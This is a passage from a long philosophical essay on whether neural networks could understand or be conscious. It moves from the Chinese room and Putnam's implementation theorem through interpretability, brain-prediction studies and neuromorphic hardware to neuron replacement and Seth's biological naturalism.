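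Its success also depended on details that shouldn't matter. With the examples in a fixed order, it got the difficult phrase right 62% of the time when the new colour was green but only 16% when it was yellow. The rules in its training had always produced between two and eight discs, and it couldn't learn a rule that repeated a disc nine times, or even one that left a single disc unchanged. Another version, trained without any rules of length four, didn't reliably handle rules of that length.

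These failures show that the network had not learned the general rules its earlier scores suggested. They don't show how it compares with people, because nobody tested people on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they leave it to the method's defenders to test this.

Their conclusion is also broader than their evidence. They write that current networks without strong built-in constraints neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, but their own experiments tested one small transformer and retrained versions of it. Large language models have since solved problems that demand long chains of exact reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result makes it risky to generalize from a small network trained on coloured discs to all current networks, although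 the Olympiad does not test systematicity.

A perfect score would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, since they allowed from the start that a network could behave systematically. An answer would have to show that the way networks represent and learn makes them unlikely to master "John loves Mary" without "Mary loves John". Tensor products show what such a representation could look like, and the modular addition network shows that training can produce a general procedure nobody designed. Researchers would still have to find both in a single network that learns language without having the structure built in.

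## Whether running a program is a physical fact

The algorithms that researchers find in trained networks matter to this debate only if running an algorithm is a fact about a network and not just a way of describing it. In January 1990 Searle assumed that computers run programs. By the end of March he was arguing that a thing runs a program only relative to someone who interprets it that way. A passage late in his January article, about what the symbols in the Chinese room mean, had already hinted at this view.

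### Chess moves and stock prices

Searle imagines that, while in the room, he decides to read the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game. Someone looking in through the window decides they are stock-market predictions. Searle asks whether the system is now giving off Chinese meanings, chess meanings or both. He concludes that people can interpret the symbols in any number of ways, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

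In his letter to the magazine, McCarthy replied that Searle had, perhaps inadvertently, made a testable claim. He took Searle to be claiming that the same text could record a conversation in Chinese and, read in a different language, describe a chess game or forecast share prices. McCarthy said that this is untrue of any text of significant length.

McCarthy's main evidence comes from code-breaking. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another letter throughout the message. If Searle were right, such messages would often have several solutions, but an English message of more than about 20 letters generally has only one. McCarthy's estimate that written English carries about one bit of information per letter explains why. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to pair the 26 letters with their substitutes. Random letters would carry 4.7 bits each, about 3.7 more than English, so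 each letter of the message eliminates all but about one in 13 of the remaining pairings. After 24 letters, roughly one pairing is left.

The same thing happens when someone tries to reinterpret a conversation as a stock forecast. If the character for "dog" is to mean IBM, the reader has to find meanings that fit for the other characters in the sentence, and keep all these meanings when the characters appear again. McCarthy expects the new reading to fail very soon. He accepts that somebody could invent a language that makes the whole conversation a forecast, but its rules would be about as long as the text and would grow as the conversation went on. No child could learn it. He challenged Searle to invent such a language for a single page of a Chinese novel.

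McCarthy is right that alternative readings are much harder to find than Searle suggests. A few systematic changes are possible, since most novels would still make sense if "left" and "right" were swapped throughout, but a love scene could not be read as a stock forecast. However, McCarthy's evidence doesn't show that the symbols mean anything to the machine. A code-breaker finds a unique solution because she already knows English and can tell which results make sense. From the solution, she learns what the message means to people who write English.

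In longer drafts of the letter, McCarthy applies the argument to a machine's internal states. A scientist might match a program's memory states to beliefs and goals, and explain most of its behaviour by assuming it does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy thinks a very different matching that worked equally well would be about as unlikely as all the air in a room collecting at one end. He leaves it optional whether to say the program really has these beliefs, but adds that people have no better basis for attributing mental states to each other. Searle would answer that people do have a better basis, because other people have brains like his own.

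### Searle's address of March 1990

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle asks what sort of fact about a brain could make it a computer. He gave the paper as a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division in Los Angeles on 30 March 1990 and later reprinted it in a collection of his essays (Searle 2008). He still denies that the mind is a program and accepts that a computer can simulate a brain, but he now attacks the view that the brain is a digital computer, whatever else a mind may need.

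Searle compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. On the textbook definition, a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, so writers on computation say that one could be made from trained pigeons, or from cats, mice and cheese.

Searle thinks this has two damaging consequences. The first is that everything is a computer. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall is running every program. The second, which he considers worse, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics." Nobody can discover that a physical state is a symbol, because it becomes one only when someone assigns it that role.

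Searle expects that a tighter definition could rule out the wall, for instance by requiring the right causal relations between the program's states. But he thinks someone outside the system would still have to assign the computation to it. He compares this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way. He therefore says that the statement that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than that it is false.

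### How the address fits with the Chinese room

Searle calls this a different argument from the Chinese room and says he should have seen it ten years earlier. In the Chinese room he assumes that computers have syntax and denies that syntax gives them semantics. In the address he argues that computers have only the syntax that people assign to them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed Searle's later book on the subject for The New York Review of Books in 1993 and found these negative conclusions persuasive. He summarised the arguments as the claims that syntax alone can't yield semantics and physics alone can't yield syntax.

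The arguments are consistent, since Searle can grant a point in one argument and dispute it in another. The address strengthens the Chinese room argument in one respect. Searle says that a person who consciously follows rules really is carrying out a program, whereas a machine only behaves as if it were. The man in the room therefore has syntax in a fuller sense than any electronic computer, yet he still understands no Chinese.

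But if the address is right, Searle hardly needs the Chinese room. In January he wrote that brains do carry out programs, and he used the room to show that this can't fully explain how they produce minds. If carrying out a program depends on an interpreter, a brain does so only in the way a wall does. Nobody would expect a brain to produce a mind just because an observer could describe it as running a program.

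### Putnam's theorem

Hilary Putnam had already made a claim very similar to Searle's about the wall in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that determines which state follows which.

A stone warming in the sun shows how the proof works. The first automaton below cycles through three states, A, B and C. The second goes from A to B and then alternates between C and B.

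| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 22.5 |
| First automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Second automaton | A | B | C | B | C | B |

The stone runs the first automaton if state A means "20.0 or 21.2 degrees", B means "20.3 or 21.8" and C means "20.7 or 22.5". It then passes through the right states in the right order, and the laws of physics explain why each follows the last. A different grouping of the same temperatures makes it run the second automaton. The method works for any automaton and any length of time, provided the stone is never in exactly the same state twice. Putnam argued that this is true of ordinary objects because their surroundings keep affecting them.

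An automaton that takes inputs and gives outputs is harder to attribute to a stone. For such automata, Putnam claimed only that anything with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that shares them. That would still be a problem for functionalism, because a person and a giant look-up table that gave the same answers would then have all the same internal states.

### Ruling out the stone

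The usual reply is that a machine runs a program only if it would also have followed the program in circumstances that didn't arise. If a cloud had covered the sun at minute 4, the stone might have cooled to 21.0 degrees, which is not one of the first automaton's states. A real implementation would have gone from A to B anyway.

Chalmers found that this requirement is not enough. A stone with a clock and a dial attached would meet it for any automaton without inputs, because the dial could select a starting state and the clock could carry the system through the states that follow. He therefore also requires that each part of the computation's state correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these physical parts affect one another as the program specifies. If each of the 80 hidden units in the pronunciation network NETtalk could only be on or off, they would have about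 10²⁴ possible combinations. A wall implementing them would need 80 separate parts that responded correctly in every combination.

Critics can try to extend Putnam's trick to these requirements. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, someone free to define states as arbitrary lists of alternatives may be able to match the whole pattern of what would have happened. The paper adds that even if Chalmers is right about computation, consciousness doesn't seem to depend on events that never occur.

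Copeland replied in 1996 that a labelling doesn't count if somebody constructs it after the fact, and he too required the machine to respond correctly in other circumstances. To find WordStar in a wall, somebody would have to run WordStar on a computer, record each step, and match the steps to movements of molecules. The record contains the entire computation, and the wall supplies only a series of different states to match it to. McCarthy's objection to the stock-market reading is similar, since the rules of his invented language would be as long as the text they interpreted.

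### Mechanistic accounts

These replies deal with the wall, but Searle had already conceded that some definition of computation could do that. They don't answer his claim that an observer always has to assign the symbols. Mechanistic accounts of computation, which Piccinini has developed in most detail, try to answer it by treating computing as something a mechanism does, as pumping blood is something a heart does. The mechanism handles its states according to a rule that depends only on differences between them, not on what they are made of or what they mean.

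Some electronic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a gate computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is. Whether it computes "and" or "or" therefore depends on the labelling, as Searle says. But the gate responds to high and low voltages in the same way under either label, and on a mechanistic account, the computation is that pattern of response.

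Even the grouping of voltages can be unclear. The philosopher Oron Shagrir described a gate with three voltage levels, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. With "high" as 1, the gate computes "and" if medium voltages count as low, and "or" if they count as high. An engineer could check whether the next component in the circuit treats medium voltages as low or high. If it distinguishes all three levels, neither description is complete. These are facts about the circuit, and they would remain true without its users.

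Searle could insist that such a circuit isn't computing until somebody uses it to compute. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it does little damage to strong AI, whose defenders can say that minds depend on the circuit's organisation, whatever people call it. Searle's comparison with chairs doesn't settle the matter either, because sitting requires a sitter, whereas one component can respond to another without anybody's help. Searle himself accepts that hearts pump blood as a matter of fact.

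### Whether trained networks are more exposed

Unlike Putnam's stone, a trained network has parts that affect one another in definite ways. Its weights determine how every unit would respond to inputs the network never receives. In suitable hardware, a graded activation could be a voltage, and nobody would have to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. Most networks run on digital computers, where strings of bits represent the activations by convention. But engineers choose the convention before the network runs, and the machine's later steps depend on it. So Searle's argument is no stronger against a network, considered as units and weights, than against a conventional program.

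Claims about which algorithm a neural network has learned are less certain. A conventional program comes with source code that identifies its variables, but training a network produces no such code, so researchers propose a translation between patterns of activation and the variables of an algorithm. They test the translation by replacing part of the network's state with the state it would have had for a different input, then checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

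Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They also ran the test on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, yet with a suitable translation they matched an algorithm for it in 100% of tests. The match must have come mostly from the translation, as it comes mostly from the labels in the case of Searle's wall.

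Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recognise this as a stronger version of Putnam's result, because the translations also correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene. The problem doesn't arise if the translation has to be linear, built from weighted sums of activations. But nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, so a linear test could miss an algorithm that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, so training does change something real.

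Geiger and colleagues accept even the strange translations as implementations in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such translation explains what a network does. A good explanation should also predict the network's outputs for new kinds of input, and a translation that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to do so. They conclude that claims about which algorithm a network runs depend partly on what people want to explain. This concedes something to Searle, but whether a given translation predicts the network's next output doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

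### The argument against current AI

Searle's argument has returned in the dispute over whether current AI systems could be conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". He says that physical processes are continuous, and that it takes a thinking, experiencing agent to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation presupposes experience and so can't produce it. For example, the same sequence of voltages can be Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a series of stock prices, depending on who reads it. Like Searle, he allows that a machine might be conscious because of its physical constitution.

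Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner confuses labelling a state with identifying it by what it does. An observer may call a transistor's high voltage "1" or anything else, but the label doesn't make the transistor switch. They accept that scientists must also choose where a system begins and ends and which variables to measure. Unlike labels, these choices can be wrong. If a scientist chooses the wrong variables, changing one of them won't have the effects the scientist predicts.

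In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue that mechanistic accounts still have the problem. If two different machines perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical with either machine. It must be an abstract type that both machines belong to, and Bishop and Nasuto say somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. But this argument would also apply to pumps. Hearts and bicycle pumps are physically very different and belong to one abstract type, yet a heart would pump blood even if nobody had ever classified it.

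Ma and Kanai's reply is incomplete because tests of intervention alone can't distinguish real organisation from invented organisation. The result about untrained language models shows that a contrived description can pass those tests too. Ma and Kanai also use mathematical measures to find the level of detail at which a system's causes and effects are strongest or most informative, but they admit that different measures can pick out different levels in the same system. Until researchers have a reason to prefer one measure, they can't always say which high-level computation a network performs, although the behaviour of its individual units is not in doubt.

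Searle's original argument, the Chinese room, requires only facts about how the units behave. He can grant that a network's arithmetic is a physical fact and still ask why it should amount to understanding.

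## How close artificial networks are to brains, and whether simulating one is enough

The Churchlands think a network's arithmetic might amount to understanding, because brains understand and seem to work in much the same way. Networks have changed a lot since 1990, and neuroscientists can now compare them with recordings of brain activity. But a network can resemble a brain in its design, in the information it carries or in the physics of its hardware, and resembling it in one of these ways doesn't guarantee resembling it in the others.

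### The Churchlands' features in today's networks

The Churchlands singled out the brain's parallel processing, graded signals, feedback and distributed storage. Transformers share these features to different degrees.

Transformers are highly parallel, since they can process all the words of a prompt at once and the units within a layer can work at the same time. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that neuroscientists often compare with brains, has 48 layers, each with an attention stage and a stage of ordinary hidden units, so it produces each word, or piece of a word, in 96 main stages. Each stage involves several operations, but the total is much closer to the hundred steps available to a brain than to the long series of steps in a classical vision program.

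The hardware is less like a brain than the networks it runs are. A graphics chip does thousands of multiplications at once, so Searle's remark that researchers usually run networks on serial machines is out of date. But the chip stores the weights in memory and processes them in separate arithmetic circuits, whereas in a brain the connections that store information also process it. Each circuit serves many units in turn, so no part of the chip acts as one particular unit the way a neuron does.

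A transformer's units give graded outputs, though a digital chip has to round them, to one of at most 65,536 values if it uses 16-bit numbers. Neurons signal with brief all-or-nothing pulses called spikes. A unit's output in an ordinary artificial network is roughly like a neuron's firing rate, which summarises many spikes but leaves out when each one occurs. Spiking neural networks do represent this timing, but the leading language models are not spiking networks.

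Transformers fall furthest short of brains in feedback. Unlike the recurrent networks they began to replace in 2017, they pass signals only from lower layers to higher ones. After producing a word, the model adds it to its input and runs again. Each layer can use stored results from earlier positions in the text, but only results from the layers below it. A high layer can therefore influence a low one only through the word it helped to produce, which carries much less information than the return fibres between two areas of the brain.

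Artificial networks match brains most closely in their distributed storage. A language model holds what it has learned in billions of weights, and no single weight stores a fact. However, a brain's connections keep changing throughout life, while developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it. If a user tells the model her name, it can use the name for the rest of the conversation because the name is still in the text, but no weight has changed.

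### Backpropagation and the brain

Networks also differ from brains in how they acquire their weights. The biologist Francis Crick had helped write a chapter of the PDP volumes, but in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) he objected that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects". His best-known complaint was that if brains literally used backpropagation, error signals would have to travel backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output in only one direction.

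Separate return fibres could carry the errors, but each would need the same strength as its forward connection and would have to stay matched to it as learning changed it. This is because a hidden unit's error signal depends on the weight of its connection to the output unit, which was 0.5 in the earlier worked example. *Local processors*, an article on neurons' branches and AI, says backpropagation is considered implausible because it needs this symmetric feedback and has to carry errors across many layers.

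In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn without an exact match between its forward and return weights, even if the return weights are random and never change. The errors that reach the hidden units are wrong at first, but learning brings the forward weights into rough agreement with the return weights, and the errors then push learning in a useful direction. In later tests, this method worked much less well than backpropagation for training networks with many layers on hard problems.

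Newer proposals use the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These cells receive sensory signals mostly on branches near the cell body, and signals from higher areas on distant branches called apical dendrites. A cell could therefore compare the two and compute its own error locally. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a simulation of this kind, in which each neuron's error is the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from neighbouring cells. The network learned across several layers under strict biological constraints.

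Some recordings fit these proposals. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* reports that researchers have found responses to mismatches between expected and actual input in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and that certain cells in the upper layers of the cortex seem to code errors. Backpropagation also requires a separate teaching signal for each neuron, rather than a single signal of overall performance sent to the whole brain. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports a search for such signals in apical dendrites, but describes the brain's own solution as still unknown.

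This evidence weakens Crick's 1989 objection, but it doesn't show that brains use backpropagation. Many other learning methods also rely on errors, including Rosenblatt's perceptron procedure, which has no backward pass.

Crick's objection concerns how a network learns, not how it works once trained. If someone guessed all of a trained network's weights by luck, the new network would respond to every input exactly as the trained one does. An implausible learning rule therefore counts against the Churchlands' claim about thinking only if it produces a network organised differently from a brain.

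### Predicting brain activity from language models

Neuroscientists compare the organisation of networks and brains by having people and a language model process the same text. A scanner records each person's brain activity by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers look for a weighted sum of the model's activations *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on that matches the recording:

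predicted response = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*a*ₙ

A layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 activations for each word, while an experiment may include only a few hundred sentences. With so many activations to choose from, an ordinary fit could match the recordings perfectly by chance and then fail on new text. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the values of *b* that minimise:

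sum of squared errors + *λ*(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + … + *b*ₙ²)

The second term penalises large values of *b*, and the number *λ* determines how heavily.

The researchers then test the fitted sum on recordings they left out. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), for instance, the scans came in nine runs. The researchers fitted the sum on eight runs and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each run had been left out once. They adjusted the activations for the delay between brain activity and blood flow. A voxel's score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses for the best layer.

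No model's predictions could have a correlation of 1 with brain recordings, because a brain's response to the same sentence varies and scanners add noise. Researchers estimate the highest correlation the data allow, called the noise ceiling. They often base the estimate on how consistent the recordings are with one another. If the ceiling is 0.5, a model with a correlation of 0.3 reaches 60% of it.

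The most cited study of this kind seemed to show a very close match. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, and GPT-2 XL explained 100% of the explainable variation in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. Even transformers with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer's architecture might be brainlike. The second conclusion would have supported the Churchlands' emphasis on architecture.

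Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced much of this result to how Schrimpf and colleagues had divided the data. Schrimpf's team had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could end up in both. This made the test too easy, because brain activity at nearby moments is similar for reasons unrelated to language.

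To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. It gives similar activations to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated activations to sentences from different passages. With the random division, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. It accounted for over 80% of the variation GPT-2 XL explained in one set, over 50% in another and nearly 100% in the third. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, this model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero.

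The evidence for a brainlike architecture did not hold up. A sentence's position in the passage and the rate at which words arrived accounted for everything the untrained transformers had predicted. Transformers like GPT-2 XL also no longer consistently outperformed recurrent networks. But every model that takes context into account still did better than models that give each word one fixed vector, so the match depends on more than which words people heard. Hadidi and colleagues add that many studies in the field avoid the mistakes they describe.

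Other recent studies find a match that is real but hard to interpret. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses measures of how much each earlier word contributed to a model's prediction. These measures reached about 60% of the noise ceiling in the primary auditory cortex, a surprising place to find anything about meaning. The researchers therefore checked whether sound alone could explain the result and found that the measures still added information in that area and in higher ones.

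*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) breaks a model's activations into separate features and orders them from general to specific. The brain's language areas matched mainly the most general features, the first 128 in the ordering. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a match between language models and brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince* in different languages. But the probability each layer assigned to the next word did not explain why some layers predicted brain activity better. That counts against taking the match as evidence that brains and models both work by predicting words.

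The most negative result is from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which compared models with controls such as random activations and the model's own activations shifted in time. No model beat both a simple baseline and the best control in any of the 414 comparisons. But this is weak evidence against the other studies, because the models produced a positive correlation in only 35 of those comparisons. Since the analysis mostly failed to find the basic effect, it provides little evidence about the effect's cause.

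Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model text. If a model can still predict words well after losing its match with the brain, then being good with words does not guarantee that a model produces them the way a brain does.

Studies that use networks to predict brain activity provide evidence about what information the two have in common, but even a perfect score would not show that they process it in the same way. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch predict each other's readings almost perfectly but have very different mechanisms. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that one layer of a network may contain thousands of features concerning vocabulary, grammar, meaning and context, and any combination of them may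 produce the match.

### Which likeness might matter for understanding

Whether two devices count as alike depends on what they are used for. A pendulum clock and a watch tell the same time, but only the clock stops if laid on its side. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed several accounts of how an artificial network would have to resemble a brain to have a mind.

| What must match | What a machine would need | Does a network on a digital chip have it? |
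|---|---|---|
| Input-output function | The same responses to the same inputs | Perhaps, if it is good enough |
| Fine-grained functional organisation | Many small parts that affect one another in the relevant pattern | Disputed |
| Physical dynamics | The brain's continuous processes, with their timing | No, though it can calculate an approximation |
| Biochemistry | The relevant molecules and reactions | No |

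Classical AI gave the first answer, which Searle and the Churchlands both reject.

Andy Clark defended the second answer in his book *Microcognition* (1989), under the name "microfunctionalism". Ordinary functionalism describes the causal roles of mental states in everyday terms. For example, a belief that it is raining combines with a desire to stay dry and makes a person take an umbrella. Clark thought a system could have states in those roles and still lack a mind. He proposed that having a mind depends on a much finer organisation, which a scientist would describe with equations relating many small units, as in a connectionist network. A system organised in that way would behave flexibly enough for people to describe it correctly as having beliefs and desires.

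Clark can therefore agree with Searle that Schank's story program understands nothing and still hold that a network might. He also avoids tying minds to living tissue. But he needs to say in how much detail the organisation has to match. If every connection had to match, no two people could share a thought, because no two brains have the same connections. The three NETtalk networks likewise learned the same task with completely different weights. If only the relations among large patterns have to match, a transformer might qualify despite its lack of feedback. The finding that brains match a model's general features but not its fine-grained ones suggests that any organisation they share is fairly coarse.

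Supporters of physical dynamics think a list of units and their effects leaves out too much. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder illustrated their view with the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms spin outwards and gradually close the steam valve. A computer could control the valve by repeatedly measuring the speed, calculating a correction and applying it. The governor does the same job without measuring or calculating anything, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other.

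Brains may have processes of this kind. Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, mentions electromagnetic fields, chemicals that spread freely between cells, and the precise timing of signals. A Turing machine fixes only the order of its steps, so it can approximate these processes but does not have them. Someone who thinks minds depend on them can be a functionalist without believing a program is enough. They could also accept that a silicon machine could have a mind, if its physics worked in the right way.

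### Mead's retina and cochlea

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, tried to build machines that use their physics to compute, somewhat as the brain does. An ordinary computer uses transistors as switches that are either on or off. Mead ran them at voltages too low to switch them fully on, where a small change in voltage produces a graded change in current. In his circuits, the currents carrying a unit's inputs add up immediately where their wires join, a sum that takes an ordinary computer many switching operations.

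His artificial retina copied part of the circuitry behind the eye. Each light sensor produced a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the light's intensity. A grid of resistors connected neighbouring sensors, so the voltage at each point in the grid settled at the average for the surrounding area. The chip's output at each point was the difference between the sensor's voltage and that local average.

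If three neighbouring sensors receive light of intensity 10, 10 and 100, the logarithms are 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting their average, about 1.33, gives outputs of −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67. If the light becomes ten times brighter, the logarithms rise to 2, 2 and 3 but the outputs stay the same, so the chip detects the edge of a bright area regardless of the overall lighting, as eyes do. This example uses a simple average, but in the real grid nearer sensors counted for more. The artificial cochlea was a chain of electronic filters, each tuned to a slightly lower pitch than the one before, so different points along the chain responded to different notes.

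Churchland and Churchland used these chips to answer Searle's complaint that a simulation lacks the effects of the real thing. The chips respond to real light and sound in real time, and their outputs are "dramatically similar" to those of a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips contain no neurochemicals, so this kind of processing doesn't require them. Churchland and Churchland don't claim that the artificial retina sees, since it has no artificial brain to send its output to.

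The chips show that some processing in the nervous system can take place in another material. But they are less useful for distinguishing real processors from simulations. A digital camera with the right software could calculate the same logarithms, averages and differences quickly enough to respond to real light. If its output went to the optic nerve, it would work as well as Mead's chip. For a retina, then, a simulation connected to the world seems to be enough, and the analog physics is only a more efficient way to do the job. Searle could accept both devices and reply that a retina prepares signals for a mind and doesn't understand them.

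However, electronics can depend on its material much as living tissue does. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits depended on how close their components were to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures, so copying the wiring diagram would not have been enough to transfer them to another chip. A machine can therefore lack a clear division between software and hardware without being alive.

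### Neuromorphic hardware since Mead

Engineers call hardware modelled on nervous systems "neuromorphic", but much of it has moved away from Mead's approach. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons, and Intel's Hala Point system of 2024 has 1.15 billion. That is about 1% of the Churchlands' figure for the human brain, though the number of neurons alone does not make the two comparable. The neurons on these machines communicate in spikes, and each chip keeps memory close to the circuits that use it, which saves energy. But the circuits are digital, so they calculate how each neuron's voltage would change without any voltage on the chip changing in that way.

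Other groups still build analog neurons. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 of them. Their voltages follow equations that describe real neurons, but change about a thousand times faster. The chip is much closer to Mead's idea than Hala Point is, but it is also much smaller.

Learning is also harder on neuromorphic chips. *Local processors* explains that backpropagation needs a coordinated calculation over the whole network, while these chips can send only limited signals between their parts. Local learning rules like those brains may use would suit them better. Until such rules work as well as backpropagation, engineers have little reason to move large language models off conventional chips. A few researchers have gone further than Mead and connected living neurons to electronics, which brings back the biochemistry he left out.

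### Replacing neurons one at a time

Nobody can build a complete brain from Mead's circuits, but philosophers have asked what would happen if somebody gradually replaced a real one. In his 1980 reply to Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips, each giving the same output as the original neuron for every input. The person would presumably go on speaking as before. Pylyshyn thought that, on Searle's view, she would at some point stop meaning anything by her words, and he offered this as a reason to doubt Searle.

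In 1995, David Chalmers applied the neuron-replacement argument to conscious experience. He reasoned that if the final silicon brain has no experience, then experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which would be strange. If it faded, the person would at some stage sincerely report a vivid red while experiencing something much duller. She would be wrong about her own mind even though nothing had disturbed her reasoning. Chalmers found it more plausible that her experience would not change at all.

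The argument applies similarly to meaning, but there it creates a special difficulty for Searle. His Chinese room argument relies on the man's own report that he understands no Chinese. The person with the silicon brain reports that she understands everything she says. Searle could answer that the chips would make her say so whether or not it was true. But he would then have to explain why the man's report settles the question if hers does not.

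Searle discussed the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and thought several outcomes were possible, including one in which the person's behaviour continues while her awareness shrinks to nothing. According to Seth, Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, something would change as the material disappeared, and the person might not notice. Block is right that the argument does not refute this view. At most, it shows that anyone who holds the view must accept that a person can be completely wrong about her own experience.

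Seth gives more weight to a practical objection. The argument assumes that a chip could exactly copy everything a neuron does, and he doubts this is possible. One example, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is that neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes. A replacement would have to detect it at an enormous number of points, not just at the connections between cells. Some spikes also seem to protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging molecules, which would make its signalling part of its metabolism too. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that differences of this sort would change how the brain worked and how the person behaved, so there would be no reason to expect her mind to stay the same.

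These examples show that an exact copy would be extremely difficult, but thinking may not require one. Brains tolerate injury, fever and the constant death of cells. People who are deaf because they have lost the sensory cells of the cochlea can often understand speech with an implant that stimulates the auditory nerve at only about 20 points. This shows that a crude substitute can sometimes preserve a function that normally depends on thousands of cells, though it doesn't settle the matter, because the implant replaces part of the ear and not part of the cortex. Anyone who argues that understanding requires biology has to show that the details lost in replacement matter for understanding, not only that they exist.

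Even if the replacement succeeded, it would not show that running a program is enough. A brain of silicon neurons still has billions of separate parts that act on one another at once. To turn this into a simulation, somebody would have to merge the chips until a single processor did all their work. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers imagines tiny demons in place of the neurons, then fewer demons who each do the work of several neurons, and finally one demon who updates a mass of paper slips. He sees no point in this sequence where the mind should disappear.

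Derek Shiller offers a reason to stop earlier. According to Seth, Shiller argues that something counts as a part of a system only if it plays its role through its own causal powers, and that the parts of current neural networks don't meet this condition. A silicon neuron would probably meet it, but a number in a computer's memory is more doubtful because it affects other numbers only when the processor reads it.

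### Seth's biological naturalism

Besides the difficulty of copying neurons, Seth offers a positive reason to think that biology matters. He uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" in his own sense, to mean that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be.

Seth starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its guesses when the signals differ from what it expected. The brain also guesses at the state of the body, such as its temperature and blood pressure, and uses these guesses to keep the body within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and the basic feeling of being alive arise from this regulation. Even single cells have to stay within limits, and they constantly rebuild themselves. He therefore sees no level at which staying alive ends and a separate program begins, and he thinks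 a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon compounds.

Seth acknowledges that his case may be wrong, and other researchers have attacked its central step. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive processing "is probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, they would be reasons to build that machine rather than to require life.

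Seth's evidence that a brain's activity is closely tied to its metabolism also does not show that only living tissue can feel. A person's neurons keep themselves alive when she adds two numbers, just as they do when she feels afraid, yet a pocket calculator can add without a metabolism. Seth's argument therefore depends on his account of why feeling in particular serves survival.

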